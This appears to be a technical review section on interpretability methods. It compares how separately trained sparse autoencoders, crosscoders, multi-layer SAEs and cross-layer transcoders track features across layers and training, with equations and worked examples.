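Absorption is unlikely to be the main reason that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption increases with longer training, but their SAEs shared more features across seeds when trained longer. They also found no absorption in their MLP SAEs, although the available test was designed mainly for the residual stream.

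### Do GPT-2 and Gemma really differ?

The two main studies of persistence seem to contradict each other. Balcells and colleagues found the most turnover in GPT-2's late layers, whereas Laptev and colleagues found that Gemma's late layers mostly carry features forward. But the studies measured different things:

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Test for persistence | Activations correlate at 0.95 or more | Nearest earlier latent by decoder cosine is also active |
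| What counts | Each latent once | Each latent on every sampled token where it fires |
| Latents per dimension of the stream | 32 | 7 |
| Number of blocks | 12 | 26 |
| Late layers | More turnover | More carrying over |

Nearly all of these differences would make Gemma's features look more persistent. The test for Gemma is much easier to pass. Counting latents each time they fire also means that a latent active on 1% of tokens counts 100 times as much as one active on 0.01%, and common latents are easier to match. When Song and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent.

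The GPT-2 dictionaries are also much larger relative to the width of the residual stream, which may make them less reproducible. One GPT-2 block covers as much of the model's depth as about two Gemma blocks. If each Gemma block preserved 80% of features, two would preserve only 64%. Gemma Scope's shared seed might also add some matches.

These differences can explain why persistence is higher overall in Gemma, but not so easily why the two models show opposite trends with depth. In GPT-2, the unstable share in the TopK SAEs fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10, so seed dependence should produce the most false turnover in early layers, the reverse of the pattern Balcells and colleagues found. If their SAEs behave similarly, some of the turnover in late layers is probably real. Their check of the reconstruction error also supports this, though it can't rule out that other latents took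 over the missing features.

In Gemma, the share of unstable features fell from 4.2% to 0.5% between layers 7 and 18, which is too small a change to explain much of the rise in how many features carry over. But the looser test could hide real changes in late layers, since features that have become more specific can still pass it.

So we can't tell from the published figures whether late layers behave differently in the two models. To find out, someone would have to apply the same measure to both, with the same kind of SAE, the same way of counting, and a same-layer baseline at each depth. The steps would also have to cover comparable shares of each model's depth.

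### False births and deaths during training

Studies that track latents across training checkpoints instead of layers have the same problem. *Features have life history. And we should care* reports that latents appear, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. It counts a latent as appearing or disappearing when matching fails between the separate SAEs for successive checkpoints.

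If retraining the SAE produced the same number of false births at every comparison, the birth rate per step would be 28 times higher in the first 1% of training than in the rest, even if the model never changed. This is because the first 1% contains one comparison over 1,000 steps, while the rest contains five over 142,000. A model certainly changes when it starts learning, but the 40-fold difference is weak evidence of how much.

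The first comparison is especially difficult because it starts from a model with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, hardly any latents were stable. Most latents at step 0 would therefore fail to match any latent in even a second SAE trained on step 0. *Features have life history* also trained its SAEs on at most 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of the shortest run in the GPT-2 experiment. Even in that experiment, short training made latents less stable.

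The study found that latents with broad firing patterns at step 1,000 were far more likely to survive to the end of training than narrow ones (43% versus 0.6% in Pythia-160M). Broad latents usually fire more often, and frequent latents are easier to reproduce across seeds, so a similar gap could appear even without any training between the two checkpoints. Replications with other seeds gave similar numbers of long-lived latents, but this doesn't show that the same latents survived.

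Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *How LLMs Learn* by not matching individual latents. They trained SAEs at six checkpoints of a Japanese and English model and compared the shares of latents that responded to one language and to both. At first, most latents fired on both languages but had no clear meaning. Latents for a single language became more common in the middle of training, and latents for meanings shared by the two languages came later. SAEs trained from different seeds can learn different latents and still give similar shares, so this comparison depends less on the particular dictionaries. The same approach would work across layers, but it can't trace individual features.

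### Ways to make the dictionaries comparable

The simplest remedy is to give every layer's SAE the same width and L0, since a mismatch in L0 causes failed matches in Gemma's early layers. This removes one cause of features falsely appearing or vanishing, but it leaves the seed dependence, since the SAEs that shared only 30% of their latents had identical settings apart from the seed.

A warm start goes further by initialising each SAE with the weights of the previous one. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this between training checkpoints. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE trained on 300 million tokens and each later one on only 5 to 15 million. Each latent keeps its index from one SAE to the next, so no matching is needed. One latent fired at first on "firm" in every sense, including a firm mattress, and by the end only on "firm" meaning a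 company. With separately trained SAEs, this could easily have counted as one latent disappearing and another appearing.

A warm-started latent might keep its direction after the feature has gone, since Yang found that decoder directions in one SAE barely moved even from random starting weights. Xu and colleagues tested whether the order mattered by starting from the final checkpoint and working backwards, and the overall trends stayed the same. This rules out some effects of the order, but latents tend to keep their starting directions whichever order is used. Xu and colleagues also say that strict tracking of individual latents isn't possible, partly because an SAE selects its latents from a much larger pool of possible ones.

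Warm starts would be riskier between layers. Xu and colleagues justify theirs by proving that, under certain assumptions, one small training step changes the activations only slightly, but the change made by a transformer block has no such limit. One could test the method by adapting a layer-10 SAE to layer 11 and back to layer 10, then counting how many latents return to their original role. One could also compare the layer-11 version with an SAE trained there from scratch.

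Another option is to train SAEs to agree. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs in parallel on the same data and added a penalty when their latents differed:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \mathrm{MMCS}(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)})\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of SAEs, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and MMCS is the average cosine between each latent in one SAE and its nearest neighbour in the other. The idea is that latents found by several SAEs are more likely to be real. In synthetic data with 512 known features, a latent's similarity to its counterpart in another SAE correlated at 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature. But agreement is only partial evidence that a latent is real, because in some runs about 15 latents per SAE closely matched their counterparts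 but resembled no true feature.

Using this penalty between layers would push the SAEs toward matching features, making features look more persistent than they are. Using it only among SAEs for the same layer is safer. Even then, two SAEs trained together with the penalty can't serve as the same-layer baseline, because their match rate would be artificially high. The baseline would have to come from separate groups of SAEs, with each group trained independently of the others.

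Pooling also uses several SAEs per layer but doesn't force them to agree. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from independently seeded SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. Some latents became less reproducible again during this training, which suggests that a few unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

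Pooling seems the best of these remedies for matching across layers, because the dictionaries for different layers never influence one another. But it requires training several SAEs for every layer, and it leaves out real features that appear with only some seeds.

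## Do crosscoders and other shared dictionaries find the same features?

Training one dictionary on all the layers at once avoids the mismatches that come from training a separate one for each. The two main designs are crosscoders and multi-layer SAEs. A crosscoder takes all the layers as input together and gives each latent one activation per token. A multi-layer SAE takes the layers one at a time, so a latent can be active at layer 10 and inactive at layer 11. The two designs give rather different results for how many layers a feature lasts, partly because they differ in what counts as "the same feature".

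### How a crosscoder works

The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues has a separate encoder matrix for each layer and adds up the results:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

It then rebuilds every layer from the same activations, using a different decoder matrix each time:

$$\hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

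Here $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and its decoder vector at layer $\ell$, written $d_i^{\ell}$, is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert x^{\ell} - \hat{x}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert$$

The second term multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the norms (lengths) of its decoder vectors. Training should therefore shrink a latent's decoder vector at any layer where it doesn't help the reconstruction, so the norms roughly indicate which layers contain the feature. If a latent's norm is near zero up to layer 4, peaks at layer 9 and returns to zero by layer 14, the feature seems to appear around layer 5 and vanish around layer 13.

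### Where latents peak and how far they turn

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model, rescaling the layers so that each counted about equally. In a random sample of 50 latents, most had norms that peaked at one layer and declined before and after it. The decline was sometimes sudden but more often gradual, and many latents kept substantial norms at most or all layers.

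A gradual rise could mean that several layers build the feature together. The researchers point out that it could also mean that one layer creates the feature and the next ones amplify it. The norms alone can't distinguish these cases.

The decoder directions varied more. One example latent kept a fairly stable direction while its norm was large. Another changed direction about as quickly as its norm declined. A third had a large norm throughout the model, but its direction changed rapidly.

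A smaller experiment suggests why feature directions change across layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output, with an encoder that read only the stream. The latents fell into three clear groups: large norm only in the stream, only in the MLP's output, or in both. A latent found only in the output should represent something the MLP computed. One of these fired on words such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and each latent that fed into it fired on one such word in specific contexts.

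When a latent had a substantial norm in both places, its two directions were only weakly similar. The researchers suggest that MLPs pass on many features unchanged but write them in a different direction.

Matching can still work despite this, because the block adds the MLP's output to the stream and the old direction stays there. If the MLP writes a copy that is as strong as the original and perpendicular to it, the combined direction is 45° from the original. Their cosine is 0.71, just above a matching cutoff of 0.7. After a second step of the same kind, the cosine with the original direction would be 0.5.

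### Reconstruction compared with separate SAEs

The crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but it used training compute about half as efficiently at large budgets.

Both comparisons count an active latent once for each layer it writes to. If we instead count it only once for the whole model, the crosscoder does far better, since it can describe a feature that lasts 18 layers with one active latent instead of 18.

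Lindsey and colleagues also tried to save compute by limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved fairly steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18. No window size stood out, which fits the wide range of layer spans seen in the latents' norms.

### One dictionary applied to every layer

Lawson and colleagues first tried a crosscoder-like design that joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. They dropped it because it produced a single set of latent activations for all layers, so they could not plot a latent's activity from one layer to the next. They also doubted that it made sense to encode the early layers, which mostly represent the token itself, together with later layers that represent its context.

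The multi-layer SAE is an ordinary TopK SAE, with one encoder vector and one decoder direction per latent. Each layer's activation vector is a separate training example, so each token in a 24-layer model yields 24 examples. Training takes about as much compute as training 24 single-layer SAEs on the same text. In three Pythia models, the multi-layer SAE reconstructed each layer's activations about as well as an SAE trained on that layer alone.

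Because blocks only add to the residual stream, the researchers expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. Across 10 million tokens, latents were active at many layers. On a single prompt, however, a much larger share were active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token.

They measured this by treating a latent's activity as a distribution over layers and computing its variance. Suppose a latent fires equally at layers 4 and 5 on one token, and equally at layers 14 and 15 on another. The variance on each token is 0.25, but over both tokens together it is 25.25, so the single-token variance is 1% of the latent's overall variance. In the real models, this ratio averaged roughly 1–10%. The variance of individual latents over all tokens was 54–88% of the variance for all latents combined, so most latents weren't limited to a narrow range of layers.

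A ratio of 1–10% is compatible with persistence across multiple layers, because variance grows with the square of distance. In a 24-layer model where activity spreads evenly over the layers and each latent's overall variance is 70% of the total, a ratio of 1% corresponds to a run of about two consecutive layers, and 10% to about six.

It isn't clear why the depth varies with the token. The model might compute the same property at an earlier layer in a simple sentence than in a complicated one. Or two unrelated features at distant layers might have similar directions, so the dictionary represents both with the same latent.

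A latent could also stop firing because the feature's direction changes while the latent's stays fixed. Lawson and colleagues applied tuned-lens maps to correct for this, but latents didn't clearly become active at more layers. The single-token ratio did rise, but the latents' overall variance fell to about 40% of the total. That variance is the ratio's denominator, so the ratio would have risen even if no latent had stayed active across more layers for a single token.

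A tuned lens also applies the same linear map to everything at a layer, whereas the crosscoder's latents changed direction across layers at very different rates. So the test doesn't rule out that many features persist across layers on a single token, each changing direction in its own way.

### Decoder norms at eight layers, input from two

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span several layers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight consecutive middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They then measured each latent's span in two ways. Norm coherence uses the decoder norms:

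$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert}{\max_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert}$$

It is 1 if a latent writes to only one layer and 8 if its norms are equal at all eight. Functional coherence has the same form but uses the effect of removing a layer from the input:

$$c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}, \qquad S_i^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{f_i(x) - f_i(M_{\ell}\,x)}{f_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\right]$$

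Here $M_{\ell}$ sets only the activations of layer $\ell$ to zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If removing one layer changes a latent's activation by 80% and removing each of the other seven changes it by 10%, its functional coherence is $(0.8 + 0.7)/0.8 = 1.9$.

In Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7, but average functional coherence was only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that decoder norms are misleading, because latents that seem to span all eight layers depend on only one or two.

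### Where a latent is read and where its feature is present

Removing a layer from the input shows whether the encoder uses that layer, but a feature can also be present in layers the encoder doesn't use. If a feature persists through all eight layers, each of them contains nearly the same information about it. The encoder can then use only the layer where the feature is clearest, which gives a functional coherence of 1 even though the feature is present in all eight.

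Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder in which each latent, by design, reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. Every latent in it has a functional coherence of exactly 1, even though the design is meant to represent features that persist across layers. This version was about three to four times less efficient than a full crosscoder for the number of latents it used.

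A latent that detects digits in *fmxcoders* illustrates the problem. It has a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8. The embedding alone determines whether a token is a digit, so reading one layer should be enough to detect one, however long the model keeps the information.

The result is evidence against the idea that a typical crosscoder latent combines information from many layers, as we'd expect it to if several layers represented a feature jointly. It also limits what we can infer about persistence on a particular token. Suppose a latent reads only layers 10 and 11. Whenever it fires, the decoder adds the same direction at layer 15, even on tokens where the model has already removed the feature. The decoder norm at layer 15 reflects only an average over tokens.

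Even this average might not describe a single feature. At each layer, the decoder learns whatever is usually present when the latent is active. If a latent detects "Paris" at layer 10, and the model has replaced "Paris" with "France" by layer 15, the latent could still have a large decoder norm at layer 15.

A more direct test of persistence would train a linear predictor at each layer to recover the latent's activation from that layer alone. The predictor could detect the feature at layers the encoder does not use and show on which tokens the feature had disappeared. The test would still need a causal check, because the predictor could rely on a correlated feature.

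### Factorised weights and layer masking

Demou and colleagues give two reasons why latents depend on so few layers. A standard crosscoder has separate weights for each layer with nothing connecting them, and its loss doesn't discourage a latent from relying on one layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, addresses both.

First, it factorises the weights. The encoder weight that connects dimension $j$ of layer $\ell$ to latent $i$ becomes

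$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\,(A_j\, B_i\, C_{\ell})$$

where $A_j$, $B_i$ and $C_{\ell}$ are small matrices and the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. The decoder has the same form. All latents share the layer matrices $C_{\ell}$, so the weights at different layers can no longer vary independently.

The fmxcoder also uses layer masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero on each token, but the crosscoder must still rebuild all eight layers. About a third of tokens have at least one layer masked. A latent that reads only one layer loses its input when that layer is masked, while one that reads several layers can still fire.

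In Pythia-410M, the two changes together roughly doubled functional coherence, to about 4, and neither did so alone. The rise is weak evidence of better features, because masking trains the crosscoder to perform well under almost the same intervention that functional coherence measures.

Probing is a more independent test. For six text-classification datasets, covering subjects such as news topics, languages and product reviews, the researchers chose the one latent that best separated the classes and tested it on new examples. Each cell shows the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall (higher is better), then the mean squared reconstruction error (lower is better).

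| Model | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 / 0.53 | 67.6 / 0.64 | 78.3 / 0.32 | 73.5 / 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 / 0.03 | 47.4 / 0.05 | 74.3 / 0.03 | 68.1 / 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 / 0.22 | 47.0 / 0.31 | 78.4 / 0.22 | 71.2 / 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 / 1.58 | 51.2 / 3.29 | 81.9 / 2.03 | 73.0 / 2.07 |

The standard crosscoder had a higher reconstruction error than the SAEs in every model and a lower F1 score in three of the four. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding by Lindsey and colleagues, who compared dictionaries with the same total number of latents. If the SAEs had the same settings as the crosscoder, as the description suggests, the SAEs for all eight layers would together have eight times as many latents as the crosscoder. However, the fmxcoders had only 16,384 latents, the same as the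 crosscoder, and they beat the SAEs at probing in every model.

Factorisation without masking gave the best probing scores and left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points. Standard crosscoder latents are clearly poor at these tasks, but reading too few layers doesn't seem to be the main reason, since factorisation fixed the problem without making them read more layers.

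Demou and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to judge which latents represented a coherent concept. The fmxcoders had 1,195 to 3,319 such latents per model, compared with 128 to 405 in the standard crosscoders. This comparison included only the version with both changes, so it doesn't show whether masking contributed. The main results also come from a single training run for each model and design.

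### Norms that depend on the penalty

Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two models, with each model taking the place of a layer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a latent whose norm is zero in a base model and large in its chat-tuned version is often not a new feature created by chat tuning. They described two artefacts of the summed-norm penalty, which Lindsey and colleagues also used in their experiments on layers.

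In complete shrinkage, a latent's norm falls to zero even though the feature is weakly present. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose only one latent is active, with activation $f$, and the feature's true strength at some layer corresponds to a norm of $c$. Training then chooses the norm $n$ that minimises

$$(c - n)^2 f^2 + \lambda f n$$

The solution is $n = c - \lambda/(2f)$, or zero if this is negative, so a weak feature gets a norm of exactly zero. This would hide a feature in the layers where it is just appearing or fading out, making gradual changes look sudden.

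In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared feature with a different latent for each model. The summed-norm penalty does not prevent this. If one latent with activation $f$ represents the feature in both models, its penalty is proportional to $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$, and two separate latents with the same activation and vectors have the same total penalty. Only the limited size of the dictionary favours sharing. Across layers, decoupling would look like one feature vanishing as another appears, which is duplication that crosscoders are supposed to remove.

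To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues took the chat-model vector of each supposedly chat-only latent and found the multiple of it that best fitted the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{\text{tokens}} \lVert \beta f\, d^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

They computed $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ the same way for the chat model. A ratio $\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ near zero confirms that the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near one means it is equally present in both models. To tell the artefacts apart, they repeated the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error. A feature lost to shrinkage remains in the error, whereas a decoupled one appears in the reconstruction because other latents have rebuilt it.

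Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents in a Gemma 2 2B crosscoder failed this test. Most apparently chat-only latents passed in a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch and has no norm penalty. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK crosscoders for this reason. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report another warning sign in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things.

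The same test could check whether a feature is really absent from a layer where its norm is zero. But it would have to use the latent's direction from another layer, so it could miss a feature whose direction had changed between layers.

There is also direct evidence that the penalty affects comparisons between layers. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. They counted a latent as exclusive to one layer if that layer accounted for more than 90% of its summed norm. Exclusive latents appeared only with the summed-norm penalty, not with TopK or a penalty on the length of both decoder vectors taken together. When the summed-norm penalty was weak and about 2,700 latents were active per token, 7% of latents were exclusive to layer 12 and 21% to layer 16. With a stronger penalty and about 63 active latents,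 the shares were 0.02% and 1.07%.

This may explain much of the difference between the two main crosscoder studies. Lindsey and colleagues used the summed penalty over a whole model and found norms that peaked and declined, while Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK on eight neighbouring layers and found nearly even norms. Without a norm penalty, training does little to remove a small but useful vector, so we might expect a norm coherence above 7 whether or not the features persist.

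Shared dictionaries also depend on the random seed. In the crosscoders for layers 12 and 16, about 73% of latents reappeared with another seed, but only 2.7% of the 50 most important ones did. Delisle and Tan traced this to one direction that dominates the activations, and the share rose to 93% when they handled that direction separately.

### What counts as the same feature

Each method has its own rule for deciding that a feature at one layer is also present at another:

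| Method | Same feature if | Can its direction change? | Can it be active at only one of the layers on a given token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by decoder cosine | Directions are similar | A little at each step | Yes |
| Matching by activations | Latents fire on the same tokens | Yes | Yes, if this is rare |
| Multi-layer SAE | The same latent fires at both layers | No | Yes |
| Crosscoder | One activation helps rebuild both layers | Yes | No |

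If a feature's direction rotates by 50° at every layer but the feature always fires on the same tokens, a crosscoder can represent it with one latent. A multi-layer SAE would need several, and matching by cosine similarity with a cutoff of 0.7 would fail at every layer.

A crosscoder has more trouble when a feature is present on different tokens at different layers. Suppose a feature keeps its direction but is present on 100 tokens at layer 10 and on only 60 of them at layer 11. Decoder matching would link the two layers easily. Each crosscoder latent has one activation per token for both layers, so the crosscoder must either add the feature at layer 11 on the 40 tokens where it is absent or use more than one latent.

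Crosscoders can also represent two different features as one feature whose direction changes across layers. This can happen if a "France" feature replaces a "Paris" feature in later layers and is active on exactly the same tokens. Some of the drift that Lindsey and colleagues found could therefore come from the model computing new features instead of preserving the same ones. Decoder matching would correctly detect a change in this case, but it would give the same result if the "Paris" feature had only changed direction.

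There is little evidence so far on how often the methods agree. Lindsey and colleagues report from informal inspection that crosscoder latents that peak at a given layer resemble the latents of an SAE trained on that layer. A proper comparison could take a crosscoder latent's direction at every layer, find the nearest latent in each layer's own SAE, and check whether a flow graph links these latents into a chain. If the chain broke at a layer where the SAE latents on both sides still fired on the same tokens, the feature would either have changed direction or been replaced by a correlated one. Ablating the earlier latent wouldn't distinguish these cases, since the later one could switch off in both. Adding the earlier direction back in after the break and checking whether later layers still responded to it might distinguish them.

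## How does a cross-layer transcoder's graph differ from a graph of matches?

A graph of matches shows which latents at different layers resemble each other. A graph made from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shows how much each latent contributed to later latents, and to the model's next word, on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

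### Where a latent reads and where it writes

A CLT has a set of latents for each layer. Those at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream at that layer:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

They then help predict the MLP output at layer $\ell$ and at every later layer, with a separate decoder for each. The prediction for one MLP therefore adds up contributions from its own layer and all earlier ones:

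$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

A CLT predicts only what the MLPs write, whereas the crosscoders in the last section reconstruct the whole residual stream. If a feature stays in the stream for ten layers and no MLP writes to it again, the CLT doesn't need to decode it at those layers. The decoders for later layers matter when the MLPs there write the same feature again.

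The residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a feature of constant size becomes fainter relative to the rest. Ameisen and colleagues found this growth in their 18-layer model, and infer that a model has to keep amplifying a feature for later layers to be able to read it. With a separate transcoder at each layer, every round of amplification needs another latent. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single latent, which fires once and writes to each of those layers.

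Latents use this ability to different degrees. In the 18-layer model, some wrote mainly to one layer or a few, others wrote strongly through to the last layer, and most fell in between. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures the share of each latent's decoder norm that goes to later layers in two open CLTs, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. At all the layers examined, latents whose encoder resembled a single MLP neuron tended to write less to later layers. This would make sense if such latents mostly copy the neuron, which writes to only one layer.

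### How an attribution edge is computed

To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the CLT and add back whatever the CLT failed to predict, as fixed "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds, so the edge from latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ is a simple product:

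$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ carries a vector from layer $\ell$ to the place where $t$ reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Without attention and normalisation, each term would be the decoder–encoder product that Dunefsky and colleagues used for ordinary transcoders. The CLT version sums these products over all the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads.

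Suppose latent $s$ has an activation of 2 and writes a vector at each of layers 4, 5 and 6. Per unit of activation, these vectors contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to the encoder value of a latent at layer 7, so the edge from $s$ to that latent has weight $2 \times (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 2$. Per-layer transcoders would need three copies of $s$, with edges between the copies and from each copy to the layer 7 latent.

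Each edge into a latent is a contribution to its encoder value on a given prompt, and all the edges, including those from error nodes and token embeddings, add up to that value. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour.

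### Shorter paths than per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT for the 18-layer model with a set of per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million latents in total. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven with only Copenhagen latents. In the CLT graph, latents at layer 1 replaced all of them.

| Measure | Example | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
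|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | Patent examiners | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | Patent examiners | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Path length is the number of edges between the input tokens and the output, with stronger paths given more weight. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. Completeness gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes other than error nodes. Each figure in the table seems to describe one example prompt, but the CLT also did better on average over 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change to the method.

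The replacement scores differ far more than the completeness scores, and path length may explain most of this. If 80% of each node's input is free of error, a path of 2.3 steps keeps about $0.8^{2.3} = 0.60$ of its influence. At 78%, a path of 3.7 steps keeps about 0.40. These values are close to the real scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. So the CLT's advantage may come more from having fewer steps at which errors can enter than from better latents.

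Matching could also shorten the per-layer graph by merging the seven Copenhagen latents into one node afterwards. The errors along the chain would remain, and one missing latent could still break it. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking", and it is much like a failed match in a flow graph. They don't report how long the per-layer paths would be after merging, so we can't tell how much of the difference in path length requires a CLT.

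A harder test runs the whole model on the CLT's predictions without adding back the errors. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on this test too.

A joint replication by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, confirms the ranking on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. On GPT-2, CLTs generally had better replacement scores even with equal parameter counts, but per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that the two behave very similarly when they replace the MLPs in an image model. The gain in fidelity therefore varies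 between models.

A design with fewer parameters might provide some of the same benefit. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that one linear map between layers, shared by all latents, could replace most of the separate decoders. This resembles the affine maps that can correct for rotation before matching. Skip transcoders are a close test of this idea because they add a linear map from each MLP's input to its output, which can carry an earlier latent's contribution forward. On GPT-2, they reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but didn't improve the replacement score, perhaps because the map also carries errors forward.

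### Thirteen latents, ten links and three features

A hypothetical 13-latent example from Lindsey and colleagues shows what each method records. In this example, features 1 and 2 last from layer $L$ to $L+4$, and the MLPs at $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3.

A perfect matching of the 13 SAE latents links each one to its copy at the next layer. This gives three chains, with four links for feature 1, four for feature 2 and two for feature 3. The full causal graph has these ten links and four more arrows, which run from features 1 and 2 to feature 3 at each of the two layers that compute it. Only the four extra arrows describe a computation.

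A graph of matches could link feature 3 to a parent by accident, if their directions happened to be close. Otherwise feature 3 would seem to have no predecessor, or would get an arbitrary one if the matching had no cutoff. Adding an SAE for each MLP would show only which MLP wrote feature 3.

An ideal crosscoder needs three latents. The first two have large decoder norms at all five layers, and the third has large norms only at the last three. An ordinary crosscoder has no edges between latents, so the only sign that the third is connected to the first two is that it starts at a later layer, which is also true of many unrelated features. To draw edges, researchers need a version in which each latent reads from a single layer, and a way to attribute its activation to earlier latents.

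In a CLT, feature 3 is one latent that reads the stream at $L+2$ and writes to the MLP outputs at $L+2$ and $L+3$. It has two incoming edges, one from each parent. The edge from feature 1 starts at a latent in an earlier layer if that layer's MLP computed feature 1, or at the token's embedding if feature 1 came directly from a token. Nothing in the graph corresponds to the ten persistence links.

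Suppose feature 3's latent has a threshold of 1.5 and each parent contributes 1 to its encoder value. With both parents present, the value is 2 and the latent fires. Each edge has a weight of 1, so each parent seems responsible for half of the activation. But removing either parent lowers the value to 1, which is below the threshold, so the latent switches off completely. The graph correctly shows where the input came from, but the edge weights don't show that the latent computes an AND.

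The CLT also leaves out information that the matches contain. No MLP writes to any of the three features at $L+4$, so the CLT graph doesn't show that they are still present. One could estimate whether they are by adding up everything a latent has written so far, but the estimate would miss any changes that attention makes. The CLT graph would also look the same if the MLP at $L+3$ had amplified the feature 3 already in the stream instead of computing it again from features 1 and 2.

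### Similarity, shared activation and attributed effect

The three kinds of graph make different claims, even when they use the same word for a feature.

| | Graph of matches | Crosscoder | CLT attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What connects two layers | Similar directions, or firing on the same tokens | One activation that helps rebuild both layers | One latent's contribution to another's input |
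| Where it holds | All inputs if based on weights, or the average of a sample | The average of the training text | One prompt |
| Links between different tokens | No | No | Yes, with attention patterns fixed |
| What researchers must train | Nothing, if there is an SAE for each layer | One dictionary for all the layers | One dictionary with a decoder for every later layer |
| Typical failure | One feature breaks into pieces | Two correlated features share a latent | The graph skips a step |

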